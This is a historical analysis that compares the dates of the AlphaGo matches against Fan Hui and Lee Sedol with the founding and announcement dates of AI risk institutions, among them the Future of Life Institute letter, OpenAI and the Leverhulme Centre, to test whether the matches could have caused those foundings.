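# AI risk institutions founded in 2015 and 2016 and the dates of the AlphaGo matches

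## The two AlphaGo matches and what it would take for them to cause a founding

AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014, built it and entered it in two matches against professional players. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in private. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the leading player of the previous decade, in public. Many specialists had thought such results were about ten years away.

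In 2015 and 2016 people who worried about where AI was heading also founded or enlarged several AI risk institutions. The term covers any organisation, research centre, funding programme or team whose purpose, in whole or in part, is to reduce harm from advanced AI. The cases to be dated are these:

- The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter on research to keep AI beneficial.
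- The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is a research centre at the University of Cambridge with partners at other universities.
- OpenAI began as a non-profit AI laboratory in San Francisco.
- Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, made the risks of advanced AI one of its funding priorities.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley.
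- DeepMind and OpenAI each hired their first researchers to work on AI safety.

AlphaGo is an obvious candidate for a common cause of these foundings. Whether it was one depends on what each founder had already decided when they heard the news, and some people heard it more than three months before the rest.

### Go, and why a program that played it was news

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture opposing stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told reporters that a chess player has about 20 possible moves at a typical turn and a Go player about 200 (Akpan, 2016, *Google artificial intelligence beats champion at world's most complicated board game*). With those numbers, looking four moves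 ahead means examining 160,000 sequences in chess and 1.6 billion in Go.

A chess program can also get by with little knowledge of what makes a position good. In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer explained that a Go program needs more, because strong players draw on a large store of past experience, mostly patterns rather than rules a programmer could write down. The mathematician I. J. Good had made much the same point in 1965, calling the principles of Go "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess".

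Good's remark comes from a short history of Go programs by Diamond (2016), in *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*. Jon Diamond, then president of the British Go Association, had written one of the early programs. Progress was slow until 2006, when researchers published a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method in which the program plays out many continuations and uses the statistics to choose a move. Programs then improved steadily, and Go players could measure the improvement in handicap stones, the extra stones that a weaker player puts on the board before the game begins. In 2008 a program called MoGo beat a professional with nine handicap stones. Another program, Zen, needed four in 2012 and three in 2013. In October 2015, the month of the Fan Hui match, the publicly known state of the art was roughly Zen's level, and Zen lost by three games to one to the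 German amateur Franz-Jozef Dickhut, playing without a handicap.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two deep neural networks. These are programs with millions of adjustable connections, which engineers tune on examples instead of writing the rules by hand. One network proposes promising moves, and the other estimates who is winning so that the search doesn't have to follow every line to the end of the game. According to Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, DeepMind first trained the program on 30 million moves from expert games, after which it correctly guessed the expert's next move 57 percent of the time, and then had the networks improve by playing thousands of games against each other. In a tournament against the other leading Go programs, AlphaGo lost one game in 500.

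AlphaGo might matter to somebody weighing the risks of AI mainly because it came sooner than expected and used general methods. Diamond said in the British Go Association's *Major Step Forward in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that he had expected to wait at least another five to ten years for a program that could beat the top players. David Fotland, who writes Go programs, told Scientific American that the leap was "completely unexpected and unprecedented". Hassabis stressed that the methods were general, with no hand-crafted rules for Go, and that DeepMind hoped to apply them elsewhere.

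In the Computer-go mailing list discussion of Huang (2016), *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the programmer Petr Baudis said he was slightly disappointed that DeepMind had not needed any really new kind of model, only known parts, good engineering and a huge amount of computing. A reader could infer that the same approach might solve other hard problems, and sooner than the experts forecast. If a Go match led anyone to found an institution, it was probably by convincing them of something like this.

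### Dates and results

Fan Hui played AlphaGo at DeepMind's London office from Monday 5 to Friday 9 October 2015. Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, refereed, and his report gives the date of each formal game. The formal games were played in the mornings, with an hour per player followed by three 30-second overtime periods. The informal games were played in the afternoons with only the overtime periods. AlphaGo won all five formal games and three of the five informal ones. The 5–0 score that DeepMind announced covers only the formal games. A contributor to the mailing list pointed out that Fan's two wins came on the first and last days.

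*Nature* received DeepMind's paper on 11 November 2015, accepted it on 5 January 2016 and published it online on 27 January. That day, Hassabis disclosed the Fan Hui match and announced that AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol in March.

Lee played AlphaGo in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 for a prize of $1 million, and the games were broadcast live on YouTube. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a running report, gives the result of each game. AlphaGo secured the match with its third win on 12 March and finished 4–1 ahead. Play started at 1 p.m. in Seoul, so the first game began on the evening of 8 March in California.

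| Game | Fan Hui, London | Winner | Lee Sedol, Seoul | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 October 2015 | AlphaGo | 9 March 2016 | AlphaGo |
| 2 | 6 October 2015 | AlphaGo | 10 March 2016 | AlphaGo |
| 3 | 7 October 2015 | AlphaGo | 12 March 2016 | AlphaGo |
| 4 | 8 October 2015 | AlphaGo | 13 March 2016 | Lee Sedol |
| 5 | 9 October 2015 | AlphaGo | 15 March 2016 | AlphaGo |

### Who knew before 27 January 2016

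For 110 days, from 9 October 2015 to 27 January 2016, only insiders knew that AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player. This undisclosed period matters because several of the decisions dated in this report fall in or near it.

The DeepMind team and Fan Hui knew the result. The *Nature* paper has twenty authors, all of whom had presumably heard the result by the time the paper reached the journal in November. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, whom the University of Toronto lists as a research contributor to AlphaGo and who helped found OpenAI a month later. Google's senior management almost certainly knew too, since somebody had to approve a million-dollar challenge match in Seoul before DeepMind could announce it. That is an inference, though, and it doesn't show when any particular executive found out.

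Tanguy Chouard, an editor at *Nature*, saw the program beat Fan Hui in October, according to the introduction to *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (Chouard 2016). The match was still secret, and the journal did not yet have a paper about it to consider. Its peer reviewers would have learned of the match some weeks later.

Some Go officials also knew before the announcement. Manning was on his way to a tournament on the Isle of Man when Diamond telephoned to ask whether he was free from 5 to 9 October, and would not say why. DeepMind had Manning sign a non-disclosure agreement before telling him more. Diamond's silence implies that he was under a similar obligation, although Manning mentions only his own. In Korea, Lee Sedol, Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation, and the secretary general of the Korean Baduk Association (baduk is the Korean name for Go) all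 supplied comments for the press release that the British Go Association issued on 27 January, so they too had heard beforehand, though it is unclear how long beforehand.

Chouard spoke at a press briefing on 26 January, so science journalists knew the secret at least a day before the announcement. Late that evening, Pacific time, Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg posted that the best human players could still beat the best programs at Go. Guarino, in *Google's A.I. Beats Facebook in Race to Win at the Ancient Game*, assumed that Zuckerberg knew what Google was about to announce. That is plausible, but the only evidence Guarino offered was the timing.

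Outsiders did have hints. On 21 October 2015, twelve days after Fan's last game, Hassabis promised "quite a big surprise" in Go within a few months, in an interview with Dario De Toffoli, an old friend from games tournaments (De Toffoli 2015, *Transcript of Demis Hassabis Interview with Dario De Toffoli*). He used nearly the same words in a video interview for the Royal Society, which the technology site Recode reported on 20 November. The British Go Association's *Go is the Game Machines Can’t Beat* directed members to the Recode article, and the American Go E-Journal's *Google’s Artificial Intelligence Whiz Hints He’s Cracked Go* (2015) reported the hint to American players on 24 November.

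In these hints, Hassabis did not mention a professional opponent, a match or a score. Anders Kierulf, a Go programmer, wrote in *Go at Facebook* (2015) on 25 November that not much was known about Google's effort beyond "just a hint". In December, the American Go E-Journal's *Google and Facebook Race to Solve Go* (2015) relayed a *Wired* article that treated the contest as still open. From 20 November, an attentive outsider could therefore suspect that DeepMind had something, but would have needed to hear from someone inside the company to know what it was. AI research was a small field in 2015 and such conversations may well have happened, but a claim that one of them shaped a founding needs evidence of that particular conversation.

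### Four periods

The match dates divide the calendar into four periods, which differ in who could have acted on what.

| Period | Dates | Who could have acted on a result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Fan Hui result | Up to 8 October 2015 | Nobody, though DeepMind's staff knew the program was strong |
| Undisclosed period | 9 October 2015 to 27 January 2016 | Insiders, and anyone they told |
| Publication to the end of the Lee Sedol match | 27 January to 15 March 2016 | Anyone, on the Fan Hui result; on the games in Seoul from 9 March |
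| After the matches | From 16 March 2016 | Anyone, on both results |

The early October boundary is slightly imprecise, because the Fan Hui match confirmed something AlphaGo's developers already had good reason to expect. Manning had played AlphaGo himself during the preliminary discussions and lost by about 17 points, and DeepMind already believed that its program could beat any other on the market.

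In the seven weeks between publication and the last game in Seoul, many well-informed people had heard about the Fan Hui match and discounted it. Schaeffer and Fotland both predicted that Lee would win. The Korean Baduk Association's secretary general thought the computer might take a game or two. One programmer on the mailing list would have backed Lee at any time, provided that somebody first explained to him where such programs were weak. Someone who made a decision in February 2016 could therefore have known about AlphaGo and thought that the best humans could still beat it, so evidence that they had read the news in January doesn't show that it had changed their mind.

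### What would count as causing a founding

A founding has several dates, which can be more than a year apart. The decision date is the date by which the people responsible had committed to the founding, funding priority or hire. The announcement date is when they told the public, and the opening date is when the institution began work. Lead time is the time from the first documented plan to the announcement.

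A hypothetical case shows how an announcement date alone can mislead. In January 2015 a professor of engineering sends a donor a four-page plan for an institute on safe machine learning. They negotiate the budget all summer, and on 1 October the donor signs a pledge of £5 million. The university then spends months finding a building and a director. Its press office announces the institute on 18 March 2016, three days after Lee Sedol's last game, and the institute opens in September. Every newspaper that covers the story mentions AlphaGo, as does the professor when reporters call. But the professor sent the plan fourteen months before the announcement, and the donor signed four days before Fan Hui's match began, so neither match can have caused the founding.

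Suppose, however, that in April 2016 the donor adds another £2 million and explains in a letter that the games in Seoul persuaded her the work was urgent. AlphaGo would then have made the institute larger, which is a much smaller effect than the newspapers implied.

Relying on announcement dates can lead us to miss a real influence as easily as to infer a false one. For example, a founder who was in the room when Fan Hui lost would have had several weeks to act on what she saw before announcing an institution in November 2015, even though the press didn't report the match until the following January.

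A match therefore counts as a cause of a decision only if all of the following hold:

1. Order: the decision date falls after the decision-maker could have known of the match.
2. Channel: there is a traceable route by which the news could have reached that person, such as co-authorship of the paper, a conversation or a newspaper.
3. Difference: without the match, the decision would have differed in existence, timing or size.

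The first thing to check is whether the institution was founded after its founder could have known about the match. This is easy to check, and if it wasn't, the match can't have caused the founding. The relevant date depends on the person. For a DeepMind employee it is in early October 2015, when the first match was played, while for a professor with no friends at the company it is 27 January 2016, when the result was announced. Passing this test proves little, since many things happened in 2016 after AlphaGo but not because of it.

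The channel requirement matters almost only before the result was disclosed. Once the result was in *Nature* and on the BBC, anybody who cared about AI had a channel, so finding one is not evidence that the match caused a founding. For a founding in November or December 2015, the case that the match caused it depends entirely on whether the founders had a channel.

Difference is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what people would have done without the match. The useful evidence is indirect and consists of plans that predate the match, budgets that changed soon after it, and reasons that the decision-makers wrote down at the time. Reasons they gave years later deserve less weight, because by then people were used to dating other events by AlphaGo.

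An effect on existence means that the institution would not have been founded without the match. An effect on timing means that the founders would have gone ahead anyway, but earlier or later. An effect on size means that the institution had more or less money, more or fewer staff, or a wider or narrower remit than it otherwise would have. People who credit AlphaGo with a founding usually mean an effect on existence, which is the hardest of the three to support. A detailed plan from before October 2015 is strong evidence against an effect on existence, but the match could still have affected timing or size. Such a plan is not conclusive, because founders often drop plans and well-timed news could rescue one that was about to fail. The order condition therefore uses the date of commitment, not the date of the first draft.

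### DeepMind's rise and the Go papers of 2014

Somebody might have founded an institution because of DeepMind rather than AlphaGo. The company was well known before it played Fan Hui. Google had paid $400 million for it, according to a Recode passage excerpted in *Google DeepMind Founder Says AI Machines Have Beat Board Game Go* (pbokelly, 2015). In February 2015 *Nature* published DeepMind's work on a program that taught itself Space Invaders and other Atari games, given only the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score. Hassabis told De Toffoli that he expected AI to be the most important technology ever, though he put "the full thing" many decades away. Anyone inclined to worry about a rich company with such an aim had grounds to do so by the spring of 2015.

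Comparing dates cannot rule out DeepMind's rise as the explanation, because that rise came before the undisclosed period and so before any decision that AlphaGo could have influenced. The content of what people wrote at the time can separate the two explanations. A memo that discusses the Go result is evidence for the match, but one that discusses DeepMind, Atari or deep learning in general could just as easily have been written if Fan Hui had never played AlphaGo. After January 2016 even this distinction is difficult to draw, because AlphaGo had by then become a large part of DeepMind's fame.

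The expectation that computers would soon beat the best Go players raises a similar problem. In December 2014 two groups, one at the University of Edinburgh and one that included DeepMind researchers, released papers on neural networks that chose Go moves without any search. The second group's network beat GNU Go, an established open-source program, in 97 percent of games. By 20 February 2015 Uberdude (2015), a member of a Go forum, had pointed to these papers as the probable basis for some optimistic remarks by Hassabis about Go. Another participant in the thread was sceptical.

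The people best placed to judge were split in the same way. The day after DeepMind's announcement, Ingo Althöfer, a mathematician on the Computer-go list, recalled advising a colleague almost a year earlier against making neural networks a central topic of a joint proposal, and called this the worst failure of intuition of his mathematical life. Another member of the list had tried in February 2015 to train a network to predict who would win, which is the idea behind one of AlphaGo's two networks. Since Go programmers disagreed this much about what the 2014 papers meant, nobody can assume that a philanthropist or a philosopher had drawn either conclusion. Someone who already expected Go to fall within a year or two would have learned little from the Fan Hui match, while someone who shared Diamond's estimate of five to ten years would have learned a good deal. Only a person's own writing from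 2015 can show which they expected.

Given these papers, a world without the match should still be one in which computers became good at Go. Kierulf reported that Facebook had its own neural-network player at 1-dan amateur level by November 2015, and Facebook's researchers were still improving it. If DeepMind had never invited Fan Hui to London, some program would probably still have beaten a professional within a few years, and anyone who needed that shock would have received it later. It is therefore easier to believe that the match affected when an institution was founded than whether it was founded at all.

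## Announcement dates: the order of events and the Future of Life Institute letter

The announcement dates are the simplest evidence on whether AlphaGo could have caused these foundings, and for one of them the dates are enough to decide. Galef announced the Future of Life Institute's letter on 11 January 2015 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). The University of Cambridge (2015) announced the Leverhulme Centre on 3 December 2015, and OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December. Open Philanthropy wrote that AI risk would be "a major priority for 2016" in its annual review, *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* (2016), published on 29 April. The Berkeley centre (CHAI) dates its launch notice, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016), to 29 August.

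The University of Cambridge dated its notice about the Leverhulme Centre Thursday 03/12/2015. An American reader could take that for 12 March, which was also a Thursday, and so place the announcement almost seven months before the Fan Hui match. The notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), spells out the month as December.

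The table gives the time between each announcement and each match, counted to the first game if the match was still to come and from the last game if it was over. "Publication" means 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published DeepMind's paper.

| Announcement | Date | Distance from the nearest AlphaGo events | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter | 11 January 2015 | 267 days before the Fan Hui match | Before the Fan Hui result |
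| Leverhulme Centre | 3 December 2015 | 55 days after the Fan Hui match, 55 days before publication | Undisclosed period |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2015 | 63 days after the Fan Hui match, 47 days before publication | Undisclosed period |
| Open Philanthropy's AI priority | 29 April 2016 | 45 days after the Lee Sedol match | After the matches |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 29 August 2016 | 167 days after the Lee Sedol match | After the matches |

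The first safety hires at DeepMind and OpenAI are missing because hires seldom have their own announcement dates. Of the other five cases, one came before the Fan Hui match, two in the undisclosed period and two after both matches. Going by these dates alone, AlphaGo could have caused at most four of the five, and the two in the undisclosed period only if someone with inside knowledge was involved.

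This count is only preliminary, because people make decisions before they announce them. Open Philanthropy, for example, named AI risk a priority cause in March 2015, thirteen months before the review in the table. It also posted a notice on 23 February 2016 that the review would be delayed, so the 45 days between the Lee Sedol match and the review may reflect little more than the staff's writing schedule.

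Using decision dates instead of announcement dates can only move a founding earlier, so it could reduce but not increase the number of foundings that AlphaGo might have influenced. AlphaGo could therefore have influenced at most four of these five foundings, although it could still have changed an institution's size after the announcement.

Closeness in time is weak evidence that AlphaGo influenced the announcements. The undisclosed period takes up 110 of the 731 days in 2015 and 2016, or 15 percent. If five announcements fell on random days in those two years, the chance of two or more landing in the undisclosed period would be about one in six.

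### From the MIT launch to the grants of July 2015

The Future of Life Institute is the only case that the dates alone settle. Its founders were the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* puts the founding in March 2014, while the institute's own *Our history* puts it in May. The later date probably refers to the public launch, which *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) places at MIT on 24 May. Both dates are more than sixteen months before Fan Hui played AlphaGo.

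AI was only part of the programme at the launch. The actor Alan Alda chaired a panel on the benefits and risks of new technology. Two geneticists discussed genetics, the physicist Frank Wilczek discussed near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn discussed the long-term prospects of AI. A week later, CSER welcomed the institute as a potentially important voice on existential risk (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future) in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014).

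The institute's first conference, devoted entirely to AI, took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. No journalists were present, and nobody was allowed to share a participant's remarks without permission. The programme is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Hassabis and DeepMind's other two founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat on the eleven-member scientific organising committee. On the Sunday morning, Hassabis spoke in a session on how and when people might create human-level AI. That afternoon, Legg joined a panel on whether an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves far beyond human ability, was science or fiction. Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, spoke in that session.

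The caption of the conference photograph lists people connected with every later case in the table: Stuart Russell, who would lead the Berkeley centre; Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who would help establish the Leverhulme Centre; Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who would help found OpenAI; and Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for global catastrophic risks. The conference is therefore a possible common cause, and an earlier one than AlphaGo. Their attendance doesn't prove that the conference changed anyone's plans. But they were interested enough in the future of AI to spend a weekend discussing it nine months before AlphaGo beat a professional, so the match can't have first drawn their attention to the subject.

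#### The letter and its reasons

The letter came out six days after the conference in Puerto Rico ended, but one participant recalled that some version of it had already circulated there, in an activity report posted by the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) at Oxford. The letter's signatories wrote that AI research was progressing steadily and that its effects on society would probably grow. They recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

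With the letter came a twelve-page research agenda, which Russell and Tegmark drafted with several co-authors. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* summarises it. Part of the agenda concerns law, ethics and economics, including liability for self-driving cars and the meaning of human control over weapons. The computer science part divides the ways in which an AI system can go wrong into four areas of research:

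- Verification asks whether engineers built the system to its specification.
- Validity asks whether a system that meets its specification could still behave badly.
- Security is about protecting the system from deliberate manipulation.
- Control asks whether people can still correct the system once it is running.

None of this depended on a program that could play Go. As evidence of progress, the signatories listed speech recognition, image classification, autonomous vehicles, machine translation, legged locomotion and question-answering, but no games. Cambridge's humanities research centre, CRASSH, published a commentary that week with a section headed "Why now?". It cited deep learning and other statistical methods, which had rapidly improved image and speech recognition, robotics and self-driving cars. The commentary put human-level AI decades or possibly centuries away. Evidently, people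 could think safety research was urgent in January 2015 without having suddenly shortened their forecasts.

DeepMind's three founders were early signatories of the letter. CSER's notice of 11 January, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), reported over 70 signatories and named all three founders among them, along with half a dozen other Google staff. The leaders of the company that built AlphaGo publicly supported research on AI safety almost nine months before their program played Fan Hui.

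They may already have been optimistic about Go, since one of the Go papers of December 2014 came partly from DeepMind. The match can't have led them to sign the letter, because it came later. Their private expectations could have, although nothing in the letter points to Go.

#### Musk's gift

On 15 January, four days after the letter came out, Musk gave the institute $10 million for a worldwide research programme. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reported the gift that day and quoted Musk's explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. The institute's own short post, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015), is dated 22 January, a week later.

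The evidence that the letter caused this gift is about as strong as such evidence gets. The gift followed within days, Musk had attended the conference and signed the letter, and he stated his reason at the time. Even so, he might still have given money without the letter, perhaps later or in a smaller amount. He was already an adviser to CSER, as CSER (2015) mentioned in its notice of the gift, and a donor's quotation in a press release is likely to flatter the recipients. Any claim that AlphaGo caused an institution's founding needs evidence at least this strong.

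#### The grants programme

Musk's money turned the letter into a funding programme, which is an AI risk institution in its own right. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) gives the steps:

| Date in 2015 | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 January | Call for proposals |
| 1 March | Deadline for initial proposals |
| 17 May | Deadline for full proposals, by invitation |
| 1 July | Announcement of the recommended grants |
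| 1 September | Payment of the grants and start of the grant period |

Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that 37 of the nearly 300 teams that applied received grants. The grants totaled about $7 million, including $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. Three projects were on systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. Another, led by Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, was on how an AI system can act cautiously when it meets something its designers didn't anticipate.

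The largest item listed in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* was $1.5 million for a strategic research centre under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's institute shared the centre with CSER. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced the money on 1 July, 96 days before Fan Hui's first game. The centre could reasonably have its own row in the table, which would raise the count before the match from one to two. The count depends on which institutions one includes, and a list of famous names will tend to leave out small early ones.

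The grant period had been running for 34 days when the Fan Hui match began. AlphaGo therefore did not cause the letter or the programme, and it did not affect when the programme started or how much Musk gave. The institute had committed only about $6 million of Musk's gift in the first round and planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas turned out to be most promising. News about Go could in principle have influenced that choice. It could also have brought in signatures, since the letter had nearly 7,000 when a magazine reprinted it late in 2015 and now has 11,251.

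### How the letter acquired later dates

Anyone who looks up the letter today may get the wrong date. Its full text is on the Future of Life Institute's website as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with "Published 28 October, 2015" near the top. That date is 19 days after Fan Hui's last game.

Other pages on the same site show that such dates are an unreliable guide to when a document first appeared. Kumar's press release about the grants is also dated 28 October at the top, but its text begins with the date 1 July 2015 and refers to the open letter as having come out in January. The conference programme is dated 12 October, three days after the Fan Hui match, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), a shorter page about the same event, is dated 2 January. The call for proposals, in the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP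 Overview* (2015), is dated 6 December, three months after the winners began receiving money. The institute probably reorganised its website that autumn and the software recorded the day each page was uploaded, though this is a guess.

The magazine reprint is the other source of confusion. *AI Magazine*, the journal of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, printed the letter in its Winter 2015 issue and the research agenda later in the same issue. The journal's website gives the publication date as 31 December 2015 and recommends citing the letter as Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues (2015), with Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman among the ten named authors. The printed page, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has an editor's note that nearly 7,000 people had already signed, from which a careful reader should realize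 that the letter was not new. A reference manager or literature database would record the December date without the note.

Both wrong dates fall in the undisclosed period, so either one would make the table show no announcements before the Fan Hui match, three in the undisclosed period and two after the matches. It would also seem very easy for the secret result to have influenced the letter, because DeepMind's founders and Sutskever, who all signed it, were insiders. A historian working from the October date could wrongly write that the heads of DeepMind called for safety research less than three weeks after their program secretly beat a professional. That would look like some of the best evidence that AlphaGo had alarmed its own makers.

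The January date is secure because people outside the institute wrote about the letter at the time. CSER published a notice the same day the letter came out, and Siegel reported on it four days later. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted more than 4,000 signatures by 18 January. By 1 February, the BBC, the *Financial Times*, *Wired* and others had covered the letter, according to *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015).

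The Future of Life Institute published a separate letter in the summer of 2015, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) lists the DeepMind team among the letter's signatories, so the two letters are easy to confuse. Both came out before the Fan Hui match.

### Older institutions

Three of the organisations whose staff went to Puerto Rico are older than the Future of Life Institute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems under control, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Price, Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees founded CSER in 2012. While at CSER, Ó hÉigeartaigh helped develop the proposal for the Leverhulme Centre.

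## Grant competition records: the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

The University of Cambridge announced the Leverhulme Centre on 3 December 2015. Before then, Cambridge researchers had to propose a centre, and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in most subjects, had to agree to pay for it. Both worked to the timetable of a grant competition, and enough of that timetable survives to date the two decisions separately.

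### The timetable

The Leverhulme Trust announced a new scheme for Leverhulme Research Centres on 10 December 2014, according to Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), an article by a university research officer. That was about three weeks before the Puerto Rico conference and 299 days before AlphaGo's first game against Fan Hui. The Trust said in its January newsletter that the scheme was open (Leverhulme Trust, 2015). Each centre could receive up to £10 million over ten years, and each British university could lead only one bid.

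Universities therefore had to hold their own contests before they could enter. The research officer gave academics a month and a half to write three-page outlines, and ten groups did so. A panel from several faculties chose one, and the officer wrote to all ten groups with the result. This was done by 17 March 2015, when the article first appeared. The officer still expected to work on the winning proposal, so that university had probably not yet sent its bid to the Trust. Cambridge had the same deadlines but may have chosen its bid somewhat earlier or later.

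The dates for outline bids, any shortlist and full bids are unknown. The Trust left them out of its January newsletter and referred applicants to its website. Neither the director's note nor the scheme news in its May newsletter (Leverhulme Trust, 2015) mentioned the competition.

Outline bids for the Trust's second competition closed on 9 January 2018, according to the University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round*. Research Professional News reported that the Trust announced the winners on 11 January, which must mean January 2019. The first competition was quicker, taking 358 days from the launch of the scheme to the announcement of the winners.

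The Board must have approved the four new research centres at its final meeting of 2015. In the Trust's January newsletter, its director, Gordon Marshall, wrote that the Board had distributed £70 million "at its final meeting of the year" (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). The centres account for £40 million of that, at £10 million each, arts scholarships for another £10 million, and thirty Philip Leverhulme Prizes for £3 million. That leaves £17 million for all the fellowships, project grants and smaller awards that Marshall listed. If the £70 million did not include the centres, those other awards would have totalled £57 million, more than half of what the Trust gave out in the whole year.

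That final meeting was probably in November. The Leverhulme Trust's *Philip Leverhulme Prizes* (2015) promised nominees decisions by the end of November 2015, and the Board had also met in November the year before. At the least, the meeting must have taken place after nominations for the prizes closed on 14 May and before the Board announced the centres on 3 December.

| Step | Date, or the narrowest bounds |
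|---|---|
| Trust announces the scheme | 10 December 2014 |
| One university finishes its internal selection | By 17 March 2015 |
| Outline bids due | Unknown; probably spring 2015 |
| Shortlist, if there was one | Unknown; before the Board's final meeting of 2015 |
| Full bids due | Unknown; before the Board's final meeting of 2015 |
| Board chooses four centres | Between 14 May and 3 December 2015; probably November |
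| Trust and universities announce the centres | 3 December 2015 |
| Executive director starts work | 4 July 2016 |
| Centre opens | October 2016 |

If the Board met in November, it made its decision in the undisclosed period. Cambridge had almost certainly made its own decision months earlier.

### The Cambridge bid

The announcements connect the proposal most closely with Huw Price, the philosopher who became the centre's director, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of CSER. CSER wrote that the work took place there and at CRASSH. *Pioneering intelligent futures*, from Trinity College, Cambridge, also credits both centres with "pivotal roles". Price said that a proposal spanning four universities could not have succeeded without CRASSH.

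Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, wrote that the centre would build on the "Puerto Rico Agenda" from the January conference and the earlier work of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, and he acknowledged Musk's support for the field. All of these came before the Fan Hui match. The centre's core concern would be the long-term safety of AI, but its remit would be broader than CSER's work on catastrophic risk and would include nearer problems such as autonomous weapons.

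The competition's rules partly explain this design. As the research officer understood them, a winning centre had to have no equivalent anywhere in the world, which gave the bidders a reason to propose something broader than CSER. The limit of one bid per university applied only to the lead institution, so Cambridge could lead, with what Ó hÉigeartaigh called "spokes" at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

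Nobody mentioned Go in the announcements. In the University of Cambridge's press release, Zoubin Ghahramani, the machine learning researcher who became deputy director, gave image recognition, translation and driving as examples of recent progress. The omission of Go is weak evidence, however, because anyone who knew about the Fan Hui match in December 2015 would have had to keep it secret. The Trinity announcement describes human-level machine intelligence as something that "may come sooner than we think", but this need not be a hint about the match, because people had been writing similar sentences all year.

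The timetable is much better evidence. For AlphaGo to have inspired the proposal, the Cambridge group would have had to hear about the match after 9 October, design a centre with three partner universities, and get the bid through the Trust's assessment before the Board met, probably in November. The group might have revised a few paragraphs in that time, but it could hardly have developed a bid from nothing. If the Trust asked for outline bids in the spring, as seems likely, a group starting in October would have been too late to enter.

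### Whether the Trust could have known

The Board probably made its decision after the match. AlphaGo could have influenced that decision only if somebody told the Board, its staff or its referees the result, and nobody is known to have done so. None of the people with a documented reason to know the result has a documented link to the Trust.

The Leverhulme Trust could have heard privately about DeepMind's work on Go. It may well have asked AI researchers to assess the Cambridge bid, and one of them could have had friends at DeepMind. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh had met DeepMind's founders in Puerto Rico, so they could also have heard something and passed it on. In either case, somebody would have had to break a confidence to help with a grant application, and there is no evidence that anybody did. The Trust could have learned of a coming surprise in Go without an insider, because Hassabis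 hinted at it publicly in November, but that hint would have been an odd reason to prefer a bid on AI to one on another subject.

Even if the match could have influenced the Trust's decision, it could not have had much effect on the size of the centre. The Trust had set the limit of £10 million over ten years in December 2014, and all four winners received awards on those terms. The University of Dundee's *£10m award to establish Leverhulme Centre for Forensic Science at Dundee* lists the other winners as Cambridge's centre, one at Liverpool on the design of new materials and one at Sheffield on climate change. Any private alarm the Board felt about AI did not lead it to give the AI centre a larger award than the forensic science centre.

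The match did not set the date of the announcement either. The Trust had been running the competition for almost a year when Cambridge and Sheffield announced their centres on the same day. The University of Sheffield (2015) noted that the announcement of its climate centre coincided with the Paris climate conference. Using the dates alone to link the Cambridge centre to AlphaGo would be the same mistake as concluding that the Paris conference produced the Sheffield centre.

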